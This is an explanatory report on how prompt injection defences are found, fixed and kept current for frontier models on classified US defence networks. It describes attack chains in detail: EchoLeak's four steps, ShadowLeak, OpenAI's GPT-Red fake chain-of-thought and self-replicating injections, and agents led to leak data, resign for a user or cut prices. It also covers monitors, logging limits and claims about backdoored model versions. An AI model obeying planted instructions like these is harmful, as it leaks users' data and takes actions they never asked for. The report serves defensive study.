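# Keeping prompt injection defences current in air-gapped, accredited military AI systems

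## Prompt injection, classified networks and authorization to operate

Prompt injection is an attack on an AI system through the material it reads. The attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or message, expecting a language model to process the text later and carry them out. The attack works because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a file as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks the file as data. Training makes a model better at distinguishing instructions from data but does not guarantee that it will.

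Companies that sell AI as an online service defend against prompt injection by monitoring for attacks and releasing fixes often. Armed forces now run models from the same companies on networks not connected to the internet. The vendor may see little of what happens on those networks, and each change needs testing and an official's approval.

### The attack

Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to summarize forty supplier reports. An agent is a language model that can call tools and take actions, and this one can search a shared drive and write files. One report contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to find the latest convoy schedule and copy it into an annex to the summary. The officer sees only a blank margin, but the software extracts the text whatever its colour, and the model follows the instruction. The officer then forwards the summary to the supplier with the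 schedule in the annex. The attacker needed neither a stolen password nor an account on the system.

An attacker targeting a closed network must first get their text onto it. This is easy in intelligence work, because analysts deliberately collect material written by outsiders, such as foreign news, captured files and intercepted mail.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model gives help its makers trained it to refuse. A document planted for prompt injection can use the same phrasing as a jailbreak, but the two attacks call for different defences. Clearances, logs and discipline address misuse by cleared users, but they do little when a cleared user opens an attachment that contains planted instructions.

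How often a model refuses users' requests and how well it resists prompt injection are different properties, though they are easy to confuse when reading about military models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had built versions for national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. That change concerns what a legitimate user may ask. An evaluator has to test separately how the model treats a command buried in a file.

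### Four parts that change separately

A deployed AI system has four parts that matter for defence against prompt injection, and an operator or vendor can change each one without changing the others.

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. One fixed set of weights is a model version. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot update it like conventional software and must train a new model to replace it completely. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement before it goes into operational use. An engineer therefore cannot deal with the white type in the supplier's report by correcting a faulty line of code. The model's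 resistance to prompt injection stays as it was on the day of delivery, while attackers go on learning. A version that stays in service after its vendor has released more robust ones is a frozen version.

The system prompt is plain text that the operator places before every conversation. An administrator could add a sentence forbidding the agent to obey instructions found in attachments, and the engineering work to deploy it could be finished the same afternoon. But the rule is only more text, and a well-written injection may still override it.

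Classifiers are smaller models that score inputs, outputs or actions for signs of attack or misuse. One might score each supplier report before the agent opens it, and another might compare the search for a convoy schedule with what the officer asked for. Classifiers, together with the monitors and rules around the model, make up the safety stack. The stack is separate from the model's weights, so a customer may receive the model without the whole stack. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the national security version has only some of what they contain. One of the three layers is a usage policy, a contract with the customer that does not stop an outside attacker.

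Tool permissions are ordinary access settings that determine which tools the agent may call, which folders it may open and whose credentials it uses. They limit what an agent can do after a prompt injection succeeds, but they do not make the injection less likely to succeed. In the example, an agent without access to the convoy folder could not have copied its contents.

A disputed case from October 2026 involves a contractor who allegedly connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon production environment for about two months. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), which relays an investigation by WIRED, reports that the contractor's credentials gave the agent administrative access, and that it could deploy software and create cloud servers. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an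 outside website with a known flaw that let attackers inject instructions into coding agents. If the account is right, an attacker could have used the flaw to send instructions to an agent with administrative access. There is no public evidence that anyone did, and Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit.

### Impact levels

The US Defense Department grades cloud environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, on a scale of impact levels (IL).

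| Level | What the environment may hold |
|---|---|
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but carries limits on access, handling and disclosure |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| IL7 | Apparently top-secret information |

The last row is the least certain because the department's published guide to cloud security long went no higher than level 6. OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*, drawing on a Pentagon statement of May 2026, names IL6 and IL7 as the classified environments that were to receive commercial models. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, a Reuters account of the same announcement, refers to secret and top-secret networks. Together, the two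 articles indicate that level 7 means top secret.

For prompt injection, the important boundary is between impact levels 5 and 6. Everything at level 5 is unclassified, although a press release about it can be mistaken for news of classified use. Level 5 work is carried on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet, so a vendor could in principle keep a link to its product there. An impact level grades hosting and data handling, and doesn't measure whether the model resists planted instructions.

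An executive order of September 2025 allowed the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War, but an official change requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Freking reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill containing the new name by 216 votes to 212 (2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). In late October the Pentagon's spokesman was still pressing Congress to enact it (Defence24, 2026, *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump’s plans falling apart?*). Contracts, court papers and news reports use either name.

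### Two kinds of air gap

A classified network is an enclave, a closed network with its own access rules and administrators. The two best-known American ones are SIPRNet, for secret information, and JWICS, for top-secret information. IBTimes UK describes both as air-gapped. An air-gapped enclave has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only by a controlled transfer. People use "air-gapped" for two arrangements that are quite different in practice.

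The first is a classified cloud region. A commercial provider such as Amazon or Microsoft runs a group of data centres for the government and connects them only to classified networks, with no route to the public internet. The region can still have many users, because anyone with the right clearance, an account and a terminal on the network can reach it, even from another continent. Cleared employees of the cloud provider maintain the region and can install software for many customers at once. These employees often do not work for the company that made the AI model.

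The second is a physically isolated machine, such as a server aboard a ship, in a command vehicle or in a locked room, with no link to any outside system. Its users and administrators are on site, and someone has to bring in each fix by hand.

The cloud region is a more valuable target for an attacker because a poisoned file that one office uploads may turn up in another office's search. Its defenders, however, can collect logs in one place, have engineers on hand, and protect everybody with one installation. The isolated machine takes in fewer documents from strangers, but the two or three people who maintain it may never have seen an injection before. Because "air-gapped" can describe either system, readers need to know which kind is meant and who can log in.

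Neither kind keeps out all text, because an enclave that took in no data would be of little use. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker cited by IBTimes UK, warns that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently after a transfer to a classified one. The same concern applies to planted sentences. A virus scanner would not flag a line about convoy schedules, and the line does no harm until an agent that can open the schedules reads it.

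### Frontier models on US defence networks

Claude was the first of these models in use. US intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the national security version, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. GenAI.mil, a portal on the unclassified network, opened in December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). The department's January 2026 strategy promised generative models to all personnel at level 5 and above, according to MeriTalk. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted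 models on classified military networks* noted that Claude was still the only leading chatbot on classified networks in February 2026.

Then negotiations over contract terms collapsed. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days. In May it announced agreements to put the products of seven other companies on secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists Oracle as an eighth. On 31 August OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. Ten days later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow within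 the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that users of Maven, a military data platform from Palantir, liked ChatGPT and Grok.

The legal dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the district court struck down one designation of Anthropic in August, and a federal appeals court upheld another, under a broader statute, on 25 September. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview on 20 November in which Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".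 Several vendors' models now serve classified work, so whatever the courts decide, an operator who runs more than one of them has to keep track of multiple sets of weights and multiple safety stacks.

The number of these systems that are agents is harder to establish. In its May 2026 statement, the Pentagon claimed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil in the portal's first five months. Yet an official who spoke to Vincent in September complained of being unable to build agents there or connect the portal to an inbox. Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon's count includes chat assistants that have preset instructions but cannot act on other systems. Prompt injection can make such an assistant give its user a wrong answer, but it can also make an agent with access to other systems send files.

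### Authorization to operate

Before a system goes into service on a defence network, it needs an authorization to operate (ATO), also called an "authority to operate". This is a formal decision by a named senior official to accept the risk of running a particular system in a particular setting. Accreditation is an older word for the process that ends in this decision. The authorizing official, who signs the ATO, is a government official responsible for the organization that bears the risk. Neither the vendor nor the engineers who tested the system can sign it.

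By signing the authorization, the official confirms that they have considered the evidence on the remaining weaknesses, judge that the mission justifies accepting them, and take responsibility for that judgement. The signature does not certify that the system is secure. The official can attach conditions, set an end date or refuse, and a refusal need not rest on technical findings. The day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model because the model's use was prohibited, according to the court's order in the Anthropic case.

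A cloud service's approval at a given impact level is different from an ATO. In June 2025 Claude was authorized for level 4 and level 5 workloads. This allowed defence offices to build on it, but each office still needs its own official's signature for the system it builds. The testing behind such approvals can take months, as it did before ChatGPT joined the list of tools for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

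An official grants an ATO after assessing the risk of a particular configuration. With prompt injection, that risk can rise after approval even though nothing inside the enclave has changed, because someone may discover a more effective attack. Newly found flaws cause the same problem in ordinary software, but there the vendor can usually correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone, which it cannot do with model weights. Some systems run under a continuous authorization, which relies on constant monitoring and an approved change process instead of a fresh review of each release. This helps only if someone is watching for injections and updates can get into the enclave.

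A commercial vendor learns of new attacks through telemetry, meaning records of a system's use and behaviour that reach the people who maintain it. It can then release a new classifier or model without asking each customer's permission. A classified enclave limits telemetry to protect secrets and limits releases to protect the mission. Both precautions seem reasonable, but they make it harder to maintain a defence that depends on watching for new attacks and patching against them.

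## How vendors find and fix prompt injections in commercial services

A company that sells a model as an online service runs every copy of it. When someone finds a new prompt injection, the company's engineers can examine what happened, reproduce the attack, change part of the service and deliver the change to every customer without the customers doing anything. Attackers then alter their wording and the work starts again. In four cases with published dates, the time from discovery or report to fix ranged from one working day to about five months.

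### Where the first warning comes from

Vendors learn of new injections from monitoring live traffic and from their own red teams, outside researchers and customers who report incidents. A red team is a group of people or models that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.

The vendor of a hosted service can monitor activity across customers and detect patterns that no single customer can see. For example, it can notice the same planted text in the inboxes of forty companies, each of which would see one odd email at most. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company looks for attacks across its "global footprint", imitates the techniques it observes and uses the imitations to improve its defences. OpenAI does not say how many attacks it has caught this way.

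Sometimes only the vendor has a record of an attack. ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. Hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research search the inbox for sensitive data, then send out what it found by visiting a web address that contained the data. Deep Research ran on OpenAI's servers, so it sent the data from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the theft could therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's security logs.

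Customers' reports are a weaker source, because an attacker can instruct the model not to mention the attack. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, the planted email told the assistant not to refer to it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen at most a broken link or image. Outside researchers found the flaw.

### Abuse monitoring and injection detection

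When a vendor says it monitors its service, it may mean abuse monitoring or injection detection. Abuse monitoring looks for customers who misuse the model, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon, and the vendor can respond by closing the account. Injection detection looks for attacks on customers, in which the harmful text arrives in a document or web page. Closing the account in that case would punish the victim, who has done nothing wrong.

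Abuse monitoring can still help, because attackers test their methods before using them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are phrasings that defeat the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by the end they needed sophisticated techniques and had set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, but it concluded that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker doing the same work and that a ban would eventually follow.

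Attackers have similar reasons to practise their prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that an ordinary OpenAI model with a single attempt wrote injections about as well as human red-teamers. It did considerably better when it could first test drafts on the target. An attacker who tests drafts on a vendor's service leaves evidence of those attempts there.

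Traces of an attacker's practice are much harder to recognize than a request for weapons advice, however. One injection that OpenAI found in 2026 contained instructions for an email assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end. A filter for dangerous subjects would not flag it, and a developer legitimately testing an agent's defences would send much the same material. The attacker can also practise on a freely downloadable model, where no vendor is watching. This is less efficient, since Wallace and colleagues found that attacks tailored to one model did not always work on another, but a well-funded intelligence service could put in the extra effort.

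Abuse monitoring occasionally gives a vendor leads about who is preparing an attack. It does little to catch the planted text when a victim's agent reads it, and banning the attacker does not recall emails already sent. To catch the planted text, the vendor needs detectors that examine incoming documents or compare the agent's actions with the user's request.

### Reproducing the attack

Once a report arrives, engineers try to reproduce the attack. This is harder than with ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs.

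The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two conventional security flaws. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could use them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first the team thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection takes control of an agent. OpenAI reports that the combined attack worked about half the time.

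If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it once has an even chance of seeing it fail and dismissing the report. Testers face the same problem when they check a fix. Even if the fix did nothing, that attack would have a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row. An attack that worked 4 per cent of the time would have to fail about 74 times in a row before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that anything had changed. A vendor with its own computers and a copy of the service can automate these trials.

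### Choosing what to change

Engineers then decide whether to repair a filter, the system prompt, the agent's permissions or the model itself. One round of testing can lead to repairs in several places. During the tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI met the UK institute's team about once a week and received more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led it to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers.

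The choice is difficult because one attack can defeat several safeguards in a row, as EchoLeak did against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and office files. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack as follows.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the wording reads like a request to the human recipient, and the classifier lets it through.
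2. The employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter. Copilot retrieves the email along with company files and follows the instruction to write sensitive details into a web address. A filter removes ordinary outside links from Copilot's answers but misses a variant notation in which the address stands on a separate line.
3. The attacker has Copilot present the address as an image. The employee's program loads images automatically, so nobody needs to click.
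4. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites. One of Microsoft's own Teams services is on the approved list, however, and will fetch an outside address given to it. It passes the request, with the data inside, to the attacker's server.

Repairing any one of these steps would have stopped this particular attack. But Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Aim Security, the firm that found the flaw, disclosed several attack chains to Microsoft. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried to block the pathways across the affected applications, but failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were so many ways in.

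Reddy and Gujral describe two of Microsoft's changes. Copilot now strips the variant links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from drawing on outside messages in certain contexts. The first change is a filter that covers only the notations its designers thought of. The second works like a permission and doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, but it makes the assistant less useful because some outside messages contain what the user is looking for.

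Retraining the model can protect against a whole family of attacks at once, but it takes longer. In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, OpenAI found planted instructions that make an agent copy them into its own output. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, describes several examples. One is the email that asked for a reply in Spanish. The assistant quoted the whole message, which passed the instruction on to whoever answered next. In another, a false system warning in a data file tricked the agent into deleting the user's report and then copying the attack into a new file.

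OpenAI disclosed the self-replicating prompt injections on 25 September and compared them to a computer worm, though it had seen them work only in simulations. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI's stated response is to train future models against them, so three months after the discovery users were still waiting for a model with that training. Outside commentators cited by Cross wanted companies to limit which agents can write and send, which would not require a new model.

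### Delivering the fix

Delivering a fix is the easy part for a hosted service. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711 with the tag "exclusively hosted service". The flawed product ran only on the vendor's servers, so customers had no patch to install or version to choose.

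The waiting happens before delivery. The table gives the published dates for four flaws, all of which involved planted text.

| Flaw | Found or reported | Fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: stolen data hidden in a link | February 2024 | July 2024 | About five months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | Four to five months |
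| ChatGPT Deep Research: ShadowLeak | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | One to two months |
| ChatGPT Agent: CAISI's attack chain | July 2025 | Within one business day of the report | One business day |

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack in the first row. A phishing email caused Copilot to fetch material from the user's inbox and hide it, in invisible characters, inside a link that the user then had to click. About a year later, EchoLeak achieved the same kind of theft in Copilot without requiring a click.

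Sources differ on when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Microsoft reserved the flaw's catalogue number on 9 April 2025, and the entry appeared on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral put the server-side fix in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side" for such a flaw. Accounts of April also differ, though both indicate that the first fix was not enough. The Decoder reported that Microsoft rolled out a first fix that month and that new problems surfaced in May, whereas TechSpot reported that Microsoft had a fix ready in April and delayed it when engineers found more flaws.

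Gruss said one reason for the delay was that the type of flaw was new, so Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain it to them. CAISI's report was easier to act on because its testers were already working with OpenAI and had early access to the product, and because the chain depended partly on conventional software flaws. OpenAI has not described the repair, but one business day is too short to train and test a new model. It probably fixed the software flaws, which would stop the chain from working but leave the model about as easy to hijack as before.

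The vendor therefore spent most of the months it took to fix EchoLeak understanding the flaw and developing a fix. An operator of a closed network has to wait for the same work, and then for someone to approve the fix and transfer it onto the network.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft counted effects outside the flawed component. An operator who ranks fixes by severity score could treat the flaw as critical or only high, depending on which score they used.

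### Attackers built by the vendor

Each of those four cases began when someone found and reported a flaw. OpenAI has also trained models to attack its own products, in an effort to find flaws before others report them. It described this method in December 2025 for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched in October. Atlas has an agent mode, in which the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. After the launch, outside researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate Atlas, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

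OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and strengthens the behaviour that led to them. Before it commits to an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond to the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model revises and retests the draft several times. OpenAI considers access to the agent's reasoning an advantage over real attackers, because outsiders can't see it.

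In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took the instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

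OpenAI then trained a new version of the browser agent against these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to find weaknesses in its monitoring and in the safety instructions it places in the model's context. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* covered the update but relied on OpenAI's description of it. The company's account shows that it can replace the model for every user at once, but contains no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer those users became. The account also does not state how many days passed between the attacks' discovery and the update's release.

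### GPT-Red

On 15 July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more powerful attacking model that it keeps for internal use. Wallace and colleagues describe its design in their paper. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

The attacker, GPT-Red, and several defending models train by competing against each other, a method called self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or preparing slides. The training program chooses a point where outside text enters the task and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, which is roughly what a real attacker could reach, and may test drafts on the defender before submitting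 a final version. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks these limits. The defender then reads the planted text partway through its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it ignores the text and finishes the task.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it learned to probe for the weakness of whichever one it faced. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it produced what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, which is planted text that imitates the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts. The model may treat this text as its own earlier reasoning and continue from it. In one example, a search result contained imitation reasoning about a nonexistent policy, followed by a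 command to send out simulated user data, and the defender ran the command.

GPT-Red also worked outside a simulation. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent that talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with details forged to make it look like it came from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. New safeguards for the machine were still being tested at the time of OpenAI's July announcement.

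### Direct and indirect injections

OpenAI's figures cover two kinds of attack. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, like the white text in the supplier's report. OpenAI reported all the figures below itself, in the paper and in its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

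| Kind | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Scenarios in which the attacker broke GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red 84%, human red-teamers 13% |
| Indirect | GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6, without outer safeguards | Under 4% |
| Indirect | Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of GPT-5.6's training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Indirect | Several benchmarks in developer tools and browsing | GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 97% |
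| Direct | Success rate of fake chain-of-thought attacks | Over 95% on GPT-5.1, below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Direct | Failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark | Six times fewer for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the best production model four months earlier |
| Direct | GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded |

The improvements OpenAI advertised most prominently, in the last three rows, are for direct injections. The indirect results matter more to someone worried about planted documents, and they are mixed. GPT-5.6 looks nearly immune on some benchmarks, but almost half of the attacks succeeded on the worst of the unfamiliar tests. OpenAI deliberately made those tests severe by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, keeping the stronger half for testing, and holding back whole types of task from training, including agentic coding. The result still matters because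 a real adversary would also look for strong and unfamiliar attacks.

Fake chain-of-thought attacks can be direct or indirect injections. OpenAI classes its benchmark for them as direct, and Wallace and colleagues report that the share resisted rose from 5.2 per cent on GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent on GPT-5.6. Their main example, however, is an injection in a search result, which is indirect. The improvement on the direct benchmark suggests that GPT-5.6 also copes better with such text in documents, but the benchmark does not measure this. A closed network still running GPT-5.1 would have none of this improvement.

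The comparison with human red-teamers also has limits. It replicates a 2025 competition with preset scenarios, and GPT-Red could test its draft attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. When they reran the human competitors' attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them.

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more tasks. OpenAI checked for this and reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities did not decline. Because OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and graded the results, an outside test of the same claims would be stronger evidence than any of these numbers.

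### How much risk remains

In its December post, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a similar warning that month and advised organizations to focus on reducing the risk and limiting the damage.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, told Nolan that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that agents lack clear boundaries on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. The later GPT-Red results count against part of his claim, because training worked against a fake chain of thought, which is hardly an obvious failure. His main point still holds, since the training makes injections less likely to succeed but doesn't create those boundaries.

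The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* put the success rate of "stronger" injections against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 3.8 per cent, and noted that a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 tries and a 98 per cent chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores an email once will probably ignore the same email again, and a deployed product has other safeguards around the model. Even so, a success rate of about 4 per cent may still be enough for an attacker who can easily send a hundred different emails.

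Vendors also can't count on finding each new technique first. Another research group independently discovered the fake chain of thought at about the same time as OpenAI. GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so the models that learn from it have had less practice there too. Meanwhile, new flaws keep appearing in products. Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 4 June, almost a year after the EchoLeak entry. It has the same title and a nearly identical description: command injection, a label that covers more than planted text, allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network.

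## What the vendor can see and change in a classified deployment

Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once and look for traces of the attack. On a classified network, the contract and the technical design determine how much of that access the vendor keeps. The table compares three arrangements.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 | A model the customer runs alone |
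|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | Not Anthropic, which can see neither prompts nor risk scores | Not public | The customer |
| Who runs the classifiers? | A monitor records scores but cannot block anything; its operator is not public | OpenAI | The customer, if it installs any |
| Who can change them? | Not public | OpenAI, by an approval process that is not public | The customer |
| Who can replace the model? | Anthropic trains a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before operational use | Presumably OpenAI, by an approval process that is not public | The customer, but it usually needs a supplier to make the new model |

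A vendor can sometimes update a system it can't observe. An antivirus company, for example, sends new virus definitions to customers whose files it never sees. A vendor in this position can still fix attacks it discovers elsewhere, but it won't learn about one that appears only inside the enclave. The reverse is also possible, if a customer sends its vendor full reports of attacks but refuses the vendor's updates. A vendor that can't change the system may understand an attack perfectly and still have to wait for someone else to install the fix.

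### Claude Gov

Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it provides the model to the department or to a prime contractor. It cannot view the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The most detailed public account of these limits is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department.

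On Anthropic's commercial service, safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which gives prompts risk scores and records them. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect what the model does.

Suppose the logistics officer from the earlier example had been using Claude Gov. Even if the monitor had given the supplier's report a high score, the agent could still have copied the convoy schedule into the annex, and Anthropic would not have known. Someone inside the enclave would have had to notice the score. The order does not specify who, if anyone, reads the scores.

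The monitor might also have missed the report. The court described it as scoring prompts, but the planted text was in a file that the agent opened partway through its task. It is not public whether the monitor counts such files as part of a prompt. The court also did not describe the monitor as an injection detector. The commercial safeguards look for activity that Anthropic considers harmful, which sounds more like abuse monitoring. An operator who wants to rely on the scores should plant test instructions in a document and see whether the scores rise.

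Anthropic cannot see users' prompts in a classified deployment, even though it has a Top Secret facility clearance that allows it to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

Anthropic still hears from its government customers when they choose to contact it. For example, it responds to feedback and requests during the department's tests of a new model. This can work well for problems that users notice, such as refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude, in its ordinary commercial version, refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. But the victim of a prompt injection may see only a normal summary and have no reason to complain.

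### How reliable the court's account is

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called most of these facts undisputed, meaning that the other side did not contest them with evidence. A court can do this even if no independent engineer has inspected the system. Most of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that his company could not interfere with military systems.

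His account is still fairly strong evidence about access. The government runs the systems he described and had a strong incentive to contradict him, but did not. Its lawyers relied on his description of the testing. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin said the declaration was useful but that she could have reached her conclusion without it.

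The government's silence is weaker evidence on details that didn't matter to the case, such as what the monitor scores or who maintains it, because the government had little reason to argue about them.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in a parallel case, argues that the department identified no genuine supply-chain risk and failed to consider narrower measures, including operational controls. It also contends that the statute in that case exists to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors. These claims concern what the law means and whether the department had good reasons, and the courts have disagreed about them. A reader can accept that Anthropic has no live access to deployed models without accepting that it poses no supply-chain risk.

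### The government's claims about Anthropic's influence

The government's case began with claims about what Anthropic could do after delivery. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo to justify treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He warned that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

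According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the emphasis then changed.

- On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the department's use of Claude or even shut it off, before or during an operation.
- A week later, his second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.
- By the time of the summary judgment briefs, the department's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

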